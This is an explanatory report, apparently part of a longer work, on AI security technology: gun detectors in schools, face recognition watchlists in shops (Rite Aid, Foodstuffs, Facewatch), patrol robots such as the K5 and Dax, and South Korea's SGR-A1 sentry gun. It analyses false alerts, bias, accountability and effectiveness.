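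A city schools official said the low number of weapons found suggested the scanners were a deterrent. That may be right, but the scanners would also find few weapons if they missed some, or if students had rarely brought weapons before. Comparing the number of weapons found inside the schools before and after installation would help distinguish these explanations.

### What evidence do the defenders have?

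These systems have found real guns. Undark reports that in January 2025 police arrested a student after an Evolv scanner led to the discovery of a loaded gun in his backpack. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a district where an AI detection system identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but the total includes fakes and the company did not tell Undark how many were real. Baltimore County Councilman Julian Jones, who had called for a review after the Kenwood incident, said officials showed him cases in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes.

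Preventing one shooting could justify many false alerts, but it is hard to tell how many shootings the detectors prevent. A student who brings a gun to school may not intend to fire it, and staff might have found it another way. A fair estimate would also have to count the guns the systems missed.

There is little independent evidence of how well AI gun detection works in schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. The paper emphasized how little evidence there was that AI had prevented shootings in places such as schools. David Riedman, who founded a database of American school shootings, calls the technologies unproven. He is not a neutral observer, because he worked for ZeroEyes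 in 2023 and his employment was terminated that year.

Better tests would be fairly easy to design. After warning the police, an independent team could carry replica guns and harmless objects such as clarinets, umbrellas and tools past a school's cameras at different distances and in different lighting. Vendors could also publish how many alerts their reviewers approve and how many of those turn out to involve real guns. Baltimore County has a partial record of this kind only because a state watchdog investigated after police drew guns on a student.

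### Would better models solve the problem?

Some of these mistakes should become rarer as image recognition improves. Undark reports that the algorithms already produce fewer false positives than earlier versions, though experts still question how well they identify smaller weapons and knives. A detector also has to be very consistent, because it analyzes images of the same corridor thousands of times a day and a single misread frame can raise a false alarm.

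Some images may not contain enough information to identify an object. The range that the NRC manual gives for identifying a person goes up to 16 pixels per foot. At that resolution, an object that sticks out three inches from someone's hand is only four pixels wide. No model can reliably identify an object from so few pixels, though a school camera close to its subject will capture more.

Looking at the scene for longer would often help more than improving the detection model. The inspector general traced the Kenwood alert to the angle of Allen's hand, and Allen's friends and the football practice would have offered further clues. Omnilert's reviewer approved an image, while the district's reviewers also received a short video and recognized the bag within two minutes. A general-purpose AI model could also review the video before anyone sends an alert. If this took ten extra seconds, the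 delay would have done no harm at Kenwood, but it could matter if someone were about to shoot.

A better model would not have detected the gun at Antioch, which was outside the view of the active cameras. At Kenwood it might have prevented the original alert, but it would not have fixed the way a cancelled alert reached the police. That kind of failure would be less frequent, though, because there would be fewer false alerts to cancel. If Engel's figure of 12 a day fell by nine-tenths, a typical school in the county would get two or three false alerts a year instead of one every two weeks. A principal who rarely saw false alerts might also be quicker to believe one.

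## Face recognition that keeps people out of shops

A face recognition system tries to establish who is present, unlike a gate sensor, which detects a body, or a gun detector, which looks for an object. Shops use it to spot people they have banned or suspect of theft. The software compares every visitor's face with a watchlist of stored faces, and staff may order anyone who matches to leave. Staff can still expel an innocent customer if the software mistakes one face for another, if an employee has listed someone who did nothing wrong, or if they approach the wrong person after a correct alert.

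### From an incident to an alert

Foodstuffs North Island is the franchisor of more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes how its system works:

1. After an assault, a serious theft or a similar incident, staff take a picture of the suspect's face from the shop's CCTV. Two authorised employees must agree that the person meets the criteria for listing and that the picture is good enough.
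2. Software converts the picture into a template, a string of data that represents the face.
3. Cameras photograph everyone who enters. The software makes a template of each face and compares it with every template on that shop's list, giving each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, now 93%, the system alerts staff. Otherwise it deletes the visitor's picture and template within 60 seconds.
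5. Two trained employees compare the pictures and respond only if both consider the faces "reasonably identical".

Foodstuffs calls its threshold an accuracy level, but a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that both pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the system compares and how likely the listed person is to be in the shop.

The expected number of false alerts is roughly the number of visitors times the number of faces on the list times the chance that a single comparison produces a false match. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 shops each have 2,000 visitors a day and a list of 100 people, and that one comparison in a million produces a false match. If each shop checks only its own list, it will get a false alert about once every five days. If the shops pool their lists, each visitor will be compared with 20,000 faces, and every shop will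 get about 40 false alerts a day.

When 200 shops pool their watchlists, they also catch thieves who move from shop to shop. But few thieves visit all 200, so correct alerts will increase much less than false ones, and a smaller share of alerts will be correct.

### Rite Aid's nationwide list

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used a pooled list in cities on both coasts. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible," listed at least tens of thousands of people, and kept their pictures indefinitely. Rite Aid settled the complaint without admitting or denying the allegations.

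Many of the pictures were poor, including blurry camera stills, phone snapshots and photographs of video screens. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

A blurry picture can resemble many people because it shows few distinguishing details. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from Los Angeles to New Hampshire. Another, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the chain's total for that period. More than 99% of that entry's alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, always "Bad Match".

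Between December 2019 and July 2020, over 5,000 alerts came from shops more than 100 miles from the one that had listed the person. These distances alone should have exposed the problem. But staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of all alerts, so Rite Aid could not have calculated its error rate.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it, or asked either of its two vendors for test results. The first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The second vendor's alerts were marked only "PROBABLE" and came with advice to use discretion, but staff had little to base it on, because the alerts they received usually left out the similarity score and nobody had taught them how to compare faces. They were supposed to call out the listed person's name before asking a customer to leave, but by July 2020 most entries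 had no name. When an alert came with instructions only to observe a customer or offer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing.

Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match, and her mother missed work because the child was so upset. In another case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave, although they described the person in the picture on file as "a white lady with blonde hair". Some customers could not buy medicine they needed, and staff accused others of shoplifting in front of their children or employers.

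The harm fell unevenly, partly because of where Rite Aid used face recognition. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the shops with face recognition were in such areas. Shops in other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system.

Supermarket News quotes Rite Aid as saying that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended more than three years earlier. The complaint's figures do suggest that the number was limited, at fewer than about 260 shops. But the FTC says the pilot was only the first stage, and that Rite Aid then expanded the system to more shops and later switched to a second vendor. It also alleges that the company did not measure false matches during the pilot, although doing so is one of a pilot's main purposes.

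The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The two sides agreed to the order in December 2023, and a judge signed it the following February. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any software derived from them, and tell other firms that held copies to do the same. The court did not order any payment to customers.

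The order also set conditions for any later use. Rite Aid would have had to test the system every year under realistic conditions and remove, at least monthly, any picture linked to two or more wrong results. The removal rule would have deleted the Bronx entry within weeks if staff had recorded the wrong matches. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), before it could try the system again.

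### Whose faces the software confuses

Besides raising camera placement, the FTC said that many face recognition products produce more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, and have higher error rates for women than for men. Its evidence from Rite Aid was indirect. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas, and alerts for entries with women's names, were more likely to have low similarity scores, which tend to go with false matches.

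NIST, the US standards institute, measured such differences in 189 algorithms in 2019. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. These figures are seven years old, and the gaps varied widely between algorithms. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no comparable gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training pictures matters.

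More recent evidence from Britain is similar. Știrile ProTV's *Mai mulți britanici au fost dați afară din magazine*, a Romanian account of a Guardian investigation, reports that the Home Office acknowledged in 2025 that face recognition was more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and women than men. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* adds that the National Physical Laboratory had found demographic differences in a police algorithm released in 2020, which officials plan to replace. Shops may use different software, so neither finding shows how often supermarket systems make errors.

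A gap like this matters more when the list is long. With 10,000 faces on the list, an innocent visitor's chance of a false alert rises from about 1% to nearly 10% if the rate of false matches for their group is one in 100,000 comparisons rather than one in a million. As in the dispute over bias at Kenwood High School, the way to check for such a gap is to compare groups' error rates on the same cameras, which Rite Aid never did.

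### Separate lists in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island tried face recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial. The Office's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same person, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches.

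That works out to one alert per shop about every three days. Staff judged 69% of the alerts to be correct. Each shop kept its own list, so the system made fewer comparisons, and the people on the list were likely to come back to that shop. An alert was therefore much more likely to be correct than one in New York for somebody listed in Los Angeles.

The staff check stopped most of the 534 unconfirmed alerts from reaching a customer. However, Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* records two people harmed by misidentification, and staff may have wrongly approached others who left without complaining.

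The Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Scanning every visitor was highly intrusive, but the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, these included keeping anyone under 18 off the watchlist, having two trained employees check matches, and raising the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%. The Commissioner still urged caution because developers overseas had built the software without enough training data from New Zealand, and he could not be fully confident that they had dealt with bias affecting Māori and Pacific people.

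The case for the system rests more on reducing violence than on reducing theft. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports that, in an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti, face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by an estimated 16%. Foodstuffs estimates that this prevented about 115 incidents, including assaults, or one for every 15 alerts. By July 2026, Scarlatti estimated that the system had prevented 369 incidents and reduced serious harm by 13% and shoplifting by 23%.

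Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* questions these claims, noting that Foodstuffs had reported 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all 320 of its shops in the six months to March 2024, then claimed to have avoided 130 in just 25 shops over a similar period.

If the 115 incidents prevented were 16% of the total, the trial shops would have had about 720 in seven months without face recognition, or roughly 49 per shop a year. Foodstuffs recorded 7,257 "harmful events" across all its shops in 2025, about 23 per shop. Foodstuffs and the evaluator probably define incidents differently, but a rate twice the average is plausible for shops that had enough trouble to want face recognition. The estimate could still be wrong, since it depends on how many incidents would have happened without the cameras, but even a much smaller effect would compare well with a few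 mistaken approaches.

### Facewatch in the United Kingdom

Facewatch supplies live face recognition to British retailers including B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct. A central part of the service is a shared national watchlist, according to a letter from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quoted in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026). One business can list a suspect, and others receive an alert when that person walks in.

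Several customers say they were thrown out or followed by mistake. The details below come from Shipton, Știrile ProTV, SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) and Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026).

| Customer | Shop | What went wrong | Compensation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Long, 66 | B&M, Cardiff, April 2025 | A Facewatch user had listed him for stealing goods worth £75. Footage showed him paying for £7 of cat treats. | £25 voucher, which he refused |
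| Jennie Sander, 48 | B&M | The shop had listed her for stealing a bottle of wine. She says no theft took place. | £25 voucher |
| Ian Clayton, 67 | Home Bargains, February 2026 | The system wrongly linked him to an alleged theft on an earlier visit. | £100 voucher if he kept quiet, which he refused |
| Warren Rajah, 42 | Sainsbury's, Elephant and Castle | The alert was about someone else, and staff approached him instead. | £75 voucher |
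| Matt Arnold, 46 | Sainsbury's, East Dulwich, August 2026 | Sainsbury's says staff mishandled a valid alert. | An apology |

Facewatch and the shops blamed human error for what happened to Long, Rajah and Arnold. That is clearly right about Long, because his face was on the list and even a perfect face matcher would have picked him out. Facewatch said that anyone who submits an incident must confirm its accuracy, and that it suspended the user who had listed him.

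Arnold's case is less clear. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Happened With Sainsbury's Facial Recognition?* reports that on his way out he saw his face circled in red on a monitor, and treats this as confirmation that the system had flagged him. The circle might only mean that the software had found a face to compare. If it marked a match, that would be hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the alert was accurate. Sainsbury's switched the system off at that branch while it retrained staff.

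Some wrong listings may be deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) cites a former security guard who said shops using Facewatch had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". The campaign group had been in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the previous year.

Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy and, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026), sent more than 50,000 alerts in a month. If the figure means that 99.98% of alerts are correct, about ten a month are wrong. If it means that the system correctly ignores 99.98% of innocent visitors, a shop with 2,000 visitors a day would get a false alert every two or three days. Either way, the figure measures only whether the system matches faces correctly, so the alert that led to Long's humiliation would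 count as a success.

The company estimates that its network prevented £64 million of theft in 12 months. It reported 55,000 alerts for May 2026. At that monthly rate, the estimate works out to roughly £100 of prevented theft per alert, which is credible only if a large share of the people flagged would otherwise have stolen something. Retailers also have staff to protect, and Sainsbury's cites industry figures of 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse against shop workers a day. Sainsbury's had the system in more than 55 shops by July 2026 and planned to add about 150 more before Christmas.

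Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reports that Tesco will match faces after an incident instead of at the door. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, condemns this as mass surveillance too. The delay gives staff time to check a match before they accuse anyone, but it also means the system would not warn them that a violent person had just walked in.

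### The British regulator and the courts

The ICO closed an earlier investigation of Facewatch in 2023 without taking enforcement action, after accepting that preventing crime was a legitimate reason to process people's faces. In February 2026 it confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about his case.

In the leading court ruling of 2026, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the Divisional Court rejected a challenge to the London police force's open use of live face recognition, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026). The law firm CMS expects the reasoning to apply to privacy claims against private companies as well. It also notes the court's remark that a discrimination claim with proper evidence could succeed in future. Shoppers would need error rates by ethnic group to bring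 such a claim, and retailers and their suppliers hold those records, if they exist.

### Getting off a watchlist

People on Rite Aid's list had almost no chance of getting off it, because the company told staff not to reveal that the system existed. The deletion order eventually removed everyone from the list. If Rite Aid had used face recognition again, it would normally have had to notify people in writing when it listed them, tell them why, and give them the picture if they asked. It would have had seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to answer it, and could not normally have kept a face on file for more than five years.

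In New Zealand, shops use signs at the entrance to inform customers about the system, and each listing expires after a set period. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* explains that anyone who can't resolve a complaint with the shop may take it to the Privacy Commissioner. A mistaken listing does less damage in the meantime because it applies only at the supermarket that made it.

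British shoppers have had to find out more for themselves. When Clayton rang the number on the Facewatch poster, a recorded message told him to send an email. He learned what he was accused of only after making a formal request for his data. Sander had to send a copy of her passport to find out why she was on the list, and Rajah sent his passport and a photograph to establish that he was not on it. Facewatch has some reason to ask for identification, since otherwise anyone with a photograph of a neighbour could check whether the neighbour was a suspected thief. But people who object to being in its face database must first send it identification such as a passport.

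B&M told Sander it no longer had any evidence of the alleged theft, including that day's footage. She got her entry deleted, but seven months after she complained to the ICO she had received no reply. Long could prove his innocence because the recording of his visit had survived. A shop could avoid cases like Sander's by keeping the footage of an incident for as long as it keeps the suspect on the list, and deleting the entry if it cannot produce the recording.

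## Patrol robots in public places

A patrol robot is a set of cameras and sensors on wheels that follows a route through a car park, shopping centre or park and reports what it detects. Some models compare faces with a watchlist, as the shop systems do. Unlike a fixed camera, a robot can collide with people. It may also carry a call button or the word "POLICE", which can lead people to expect help that it cannot give.

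### What the robot does and what people do

The best-known American model is the K5, made by the California company Knightscope. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) describes it as five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds (136 kg). It has a video camera, thermal imaging, a laser range finder, radar, air quality sensors and a microphone. According to Knightscope, it usually travels at about 1 mph.

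The K5 can follow its route, steer round obstacles and play messages without a driver, but judging people is much harder. When police in Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, asked their council to approve a K5, they wrote that it could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal", according to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. The robot was supposed to do this by checking faces, number plates and smartphones against a blacklist. The records the police released gave no criteria for listing anyone, so a match would show only that someone had listed that face, plate or phone, for reasons the robot could not assess.

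Patrol robots can rely on people more than a passer-by might guess. The Dax robot, made by Daxbot in Oregon, is 3 feet 2 inches tall and has cartoon eyes that turn into hearts. A Daxbot executive told Phoenix New Times (2025) that some of its reactions are automatic, but that operators at the company's headquarters take over for harder decisions and probably answer any complicated question. The local security firm watches a live feed and can send a guard. Daxbot's *Austin Security Robots for 24/7 Property Patrol* adds that the company's staff verify an incident before they alert anyone else. A person is therefore involved before a guard is called, but not necessarily before someone is told to leave.

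Most patrol robots carry no weapon because their makers sell them as observers. Knightscope (2021) says its robots "deter, detect and report", and Daxbot wanted a machine that would not make public places unpleasant. The spring gun cases give owners another reason not to arm a robot against thieves. Armed drones and turrets exist, but they are a different kind of product.

An unarmed robot can still hurt someone because it is heavy. A 136 kg K5 moving at 1 mph has about 14 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a fifth of what a 70 kg adult has at a normal walking pace, so a bump may not be severe. The robot is more dangerous if it rolls over a toddler's foot, because each wheel carries part of its weight.

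### The collision in Palo Alto

On 7 July 2016, a K5 patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng. Crowe reported conflicting accounts from the boy's parents and Knightscope. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) adds that, according to the family, the boy's foot was not broken.

| | The family | Knightscope |
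|---|---|---|
| The contact | The robot hit the boy's head and he fell face down. | The robot veered left to avoid the boy, but he ran backwards into its front quarter. |
| What the robot did next | It kept moving forward and ran over his right foot. | It stopped, and the boy fell. It moved off after his guardians had picked him up. |
| Injuries | A swollen but unbroken foot and a scraped leg | A scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling |
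| Earlier incidents | A guard said the robot had hurt another child days before. | None reported in more than 35,000 hours of operation |

Knightscope supported its account with data from the robot. The sensors had registered no vibration alert, and the motors had not cut out as they would if the robot met an obstacle. But Knightscope agreed that the boy had run into the robot, so the vibration sensor had missed at least one contact. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that the wheel missed his foot. The motor data are somewhat better evidence, though a foot that small might not have resisted the wheel enough to make the motors cut out.

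The swollen foot fits the family's account better, but a toddler can also hurt his foot in a fall. Video from the robot might have shown what happened, but Knightscope's statement did not mention any. The company apologised publicly for what it called a "freakish accident" and invited the family to its headquarters.

### When a child runs towards the robot

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) explain in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that a robot usually steers by generating many possible paths, rejecting those that would hit something and choosing the best of the rest, often the shortest. It repeats this process as new sensor readings arrive. Newer planners also try to predict where people will go, but a toddler can change direction too suddenly for them to predict.

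Suppose a child one metre away runs at 1.5 metres a second towards a robot moving at 0.45 metres a second. They will meet in about half a second. In that time the robot can travel only 23 cm, which is too little to get a machine of this size out of the way, and a swerve may take it towards the child's next step. Stopping at once is safer because the child then runs into a stationary object, although it doesn't prevent the collision.

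The robot's behaviour after contact matters just as much. If it does not detect the contact and keeps going, as the family alleged, it can roll over whatever is in front of the wheel. If it stops on a foot, it has to move off again, much as a powered gate must back away from whatever it has trapped. According to Knightscope, the robot stopped in time, but the company's account does not cover how it would detect a foot under its wheel.

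Designers can also limit the harm from unavoidable collisions. In November 2026, according to iNews24, a child in a South Korean restaurant glanced back, then turned round and collided with a serving robot carrying hot soup, suffering second-degree burns. The parent pointed out that the robot could have carried the food lower or under a cover. Patrol robots could similarly be made light, with soft edges and guards that keep feet away from the wheels.

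Patrol robots can also hit stationary objects. On 28 September 2026 a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table in the square outside Hwajeong station and broke about 20 flower pots. Kim (2026), in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*, reports that the robot had not recognised the lower part of the table as an obstacle. Folding tables are hard for range sensors to detect because the space below the top is mostly empty. The police said their insurance would pay for the damage. Nobody was reported hurt, but a robot with this weakness might also miss a pushchair or an outstretched leg.

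Safety rules for patrol robots are less specific than those for gates. *Risk Assessment of Urban Patrol Robots Using CPTED*, by Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2023), found that South Korean companies were using ISO 13482, an international standard for personal service robots. The researchers called for standards suited to patrol work, because pedestrians know little about the robot or its dangers and city streets are hard to control.

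### A button that did not reach the police

Huntington Park introduced its K5 in June 2019 under the name "HP RoboCop". The police chief, Cosme Lozano, welcomed it as "an official member of the police force", and officials said it would give police 360-degree video, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New 'RoboCop' may be coming to a city near you* (2019). In a news release quoted by Security Today (2019), the city called it an extra set of eyes for places police might not have time to patrol.

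That year a fight broke out in the car park of Salt Lake Park, where the robot was on patrol. Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button several times. It played a message asking her to step out of the way and continued along its route, pausing occasionally to play a reminder to keep the park clean. Someone else had to phone 911. About 15 minutes later a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

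The button had worked, but the call went to Knightscope because nobody had yet connected the button to the police department. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, which draws on reporting by NBC News, adds that the police could not view the robot's live video either. The city had announced the robot as an extra pair of eyes for the police before they had access to this video.

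A person had already recognised the emergency and asked for help, so this failure differs from a missed detection. The robot's button looked like a direct line to the police, and trying it delayed that help. It is unclear how much the delay mattered to the injured woman, but after a heart attack or a stabbing, a delay of a few minutes could be fatal. The city could have covered the button until it worked, or put a sticker on it telling people to dial 911.

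Knightscope and the city fixed the connection, and by February 2020 the button reached police dispatchers, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). A caller still needs a sign that a person has answered, such as a voice, so that she knows to use her phone if nobody does.

### Orders to leave in Tempe

In January 2025 three Dax robots began patrolling IDEA Tempe, a privately owned business campus in Arizona. One evening three men in their early twenties rode motorised boards onto the property, and the robots told them they were trespassing. Phoenix New Times reported that Adam Pioth, a local man who had grown fond of the machines, persuaded the men not to kick them. Pioth became known for videos in which he hid from a robot, put a sticker on it and blew cannabis smoke at it.

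A landowner may generally tell strangers to leave, in person or by loudspeaker. But a robot that gives the order to everyone will also give it to tenants, their visitors and people who are lost. The mistake does little harm if they can walk on or explain themselves to an operator. It becomes more serious when people who can arrest them get involved. Two police officers later told Pioth not to return, after someone accused him of trespassing and damaging the robots. He denied damaging them and said he had protected them.

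Pioth said the robots later stopped shouting at him and would instead pause, look at him and move slowly on. They had gone by March 2026.

### Why many programmes ended

Proof News, a non-profit news organisation, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. It published the count jointly with 404 Media in *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* (2026). The reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, so they probably missed unpublicised deployments on private sites, where robots may be more likely to stay in use. Some of the 13 were pilots with a planned end date. Many well-publicised programmes did not last, but the count does not give a failure rate for the industry.

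| Programme | How it ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Times Square subway station, New York (K5) | The pilot expired in 2024. | The city did not answer the reporters' questions. |
| San Antonio International Airport (Knightscope) | The airport declined a $21,000 lease after a one-month test in 2024. | The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating, finding its way and responding to door alarms. |
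| Salem, Oregon (three Dax robots) | A three-month pilot ended in April 2026. | No further funding |
| IDEA Tempe, Arizona (Dax) | The robots had gone by March 2026. | The campus did not answer. |
| Dublin, Ohio (Knightscope) | The city withdrew the robot in May 2026, after less than ten months. | It did not fully meet operational needs. |

In Dublin, Ohio, the police robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. The city paid just over $128,000 for two robots but deployed only one, and expected to get about $60,000 back, according to WHIO-TV's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs*.

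Public opposition ended other programmes. A San Francisco animal shelter gave up its Knightscope robot in December 2017, as Morris (2017) reported in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*. In 2021, New York's police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robotic dog after critics called it a surveillance tool tested on poor communities.

Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, would not discuss the cancelled programmes with Proof News. He said neither technology nor people can do everything, but the combination "can be very powerful". The company has bought a firm that supplies human guards, and Knightscope (2026) now sells robots together with guards and remote monitoring staff. Daxbot did not answer questions about Salem and Tempe. It now sends robots to check whether pavements are accessible to disabled people.

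Other buyers still want patrol robots. Huntington Park renewed its contract for a sixth year in 2024, according to Knightscope (2024). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police to push ahead with $33M patrol robot plan* reports that South Korea's police plan to spend 45 billion won ($33.6 million) on 300 patrol robots in 2027. The number of officers on public safety duty has fallen by about 2,000 since 2023, which helps explain the robots' appeal. But a robot in Suwon has broken down often and taken a long time to repair. Lawmaker Kang Myoung-gu also objects that nobody has proved that the robots prevent crime.

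### Do the robots reduce crime?

Huntington Park has the most detailed figures. Its police compared Salt Lake Park from June to December 2018, before the robot arrived, with the same months of 2019.

| | 2018, no robot | 2019, with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Police activity entries | 277 | 249 |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 |
| Citations | 120 | 38 |

The fall in crime reports is probably too large to be chance. If reports came in independently and at the same underlying rate in both years, a difference this big would occur only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. But the police studied one park and had no similar park without a robot to compare it with. The city brought in the robot because residents were worried about safety, and crime often falls after an unusually bad spell. The drop in citations is even harder to interpret, since officers write them. It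 could mean that visitors behaved better, or that officers visited less often because of the robot.

MuckRock found a charge of $8,000 a month on the city's invoices, which comes to $56,000 over seven months. If the robot caused the entire drop of 22 reports, the city paid about $2,500 for each report avoided. That could be a reasonable price for preventing assaults but not graffiti.

Salem's experience shows that a simple comparison can mislead. Complaints about the parking garage were "drastically down" after the Dax robots left, and a police sergeant could not tell whether traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols had caused the drop. Daxbot's *Autonomous Security Robots for 24/7 Patrol* advertises "up to 90%" crime deterrence. Testing such a claim would require moving robots at random among similar sites and comparing the crimes recorded with and without them.

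Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that visible cameras can sometimes deter crime, but told Proof News that robots are "more optics than results". Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argues that AI fails badly in the ambiguous situations that guards face every day. Newer models are much better at interpreting a scene than the software of 2019, so her objection may weaken. A newer model would not have connected Guebara's call to the police, though, and a cheaper fixed camera could run the same software.

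### When may a person push back?

Zhu and colleagues, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, set out how American self-defence law might apply to a robot on the street. A person must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, even if they are mistaken, and must respond in proportion to the threat. Force used after the danger has passed does not qualify, and American courts have not accepted an invasion of privacy in place of physical harm. Someone who knocks over a K5 because they resent being filmed therefore can't plead self-defence.

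A robot is property and has no right to protect itself, so a person may be justified in destroying it to avoid an injury that would not justify killing a human attacker.

It is harder to decide what counts as a reasonable fear. People have years of practice reading one another, and know that a man who steps back from a fight is probably giving up. They have no such experience with robots, so Zhu and colleagues argue that courts should hold someone who misreads one to a lower standard. Their proposal is not settled law, and the case for it should weaken as robots become familiar. A jury might also question why someone could not step away from a machine moving at 1 mph.

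In the most convincing example, a robot quietly follows a tired person home at night, keeping what its planner treats as a safe distance, then speeds up to pass. Each movement is sensible, but together they resemble stalking. Something similar happened in Macao, where a 70-year-old woman looked up from her phone and found a humanoid robot standing behind her. Mediafax's *Un robot a fost escortat de polițiști* reports that she screamed at it and it raised both arms. It had been waiting for her to move so that it could get past. It never touched her, but she went to hospital. If she had shoved it away, she could plausibly have claimed self-defence.

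Two of the other examples are weaker. In one, a robot tries to stay in the middle of a person's view and blocks their view of the bus numbers. In the other, a legged robot bumps into someone at a corner and sits down. Both could be alarming, but a sitting robot poses little threat of imminent harm.

The engineers recommend that companies state publicly that a person's safety comes before the robot's. They also suggest making robots noticeable instead of quiet, and agreeing on what their lights mean. These measures would also protect the robots, because fewer people would mistake them for a threat.

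Attacking a robot that threatens nobody is ordinary property damage. Reisinger (2017) reports that police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man who had allegedly knocked over a K5. The men in Tempe would have had no better excuse for attacking a robot, since an order to leave is not a physical threat. A parent who sees a 136 kg robot rolling over a child's foot has a much stronger case, because the law also allows people to defend others. That parent could push the robot over, even if this broke it, but could not return to damage it after the danger had passed.

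## Automated weapons on borders, in homes and in schools

Most makers of patrol robots leave them unarmed, but some armies have put machine guns on devices that do a similar job. The best known is the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that South Korea began developing in 2003 for the demilitarized zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide along its border with North Korea. South Korea has about half as many soldiers as the North, and human sentries get cold and tired. Samsung Techwin and Korea University led the project and had prototypes by 2006.

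### A gun that asks for a password

The SGR-A1 uses a heat-sensing camera to find people, and other cameras and a laser rangefinder to follow them. Security Informed, a trade website, puts its range at 4 km for detection and 2 km for tracking, and half that at night. The system treats anyone in the DMZ as an enemy until they prove otherwise. It demands a password, and voice recognition software checks the answer. If the person doesn't give the right password in time, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a light machine gun. A soldier monitoring the gun can talk to the intruder through it and override it.

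According to a press report reproduced on DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*, the challenge comes at a distance of ten metres, though the claim is poorly sourced. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers that distance in under seven seconds, which is very little time to hear the challenge, understand it and reply.

Answering with the correct password is good evidence that the speaker belongs to the South Korean side, but a wrong answer or silence shows only that the person doesn't know the password.

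### Could it fire on its own?

According to a 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University, either a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could fire it in a fully automatic mode. Several large news organisations also reported that the gun could act alone. Samsung Techwin denied this, and its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures."

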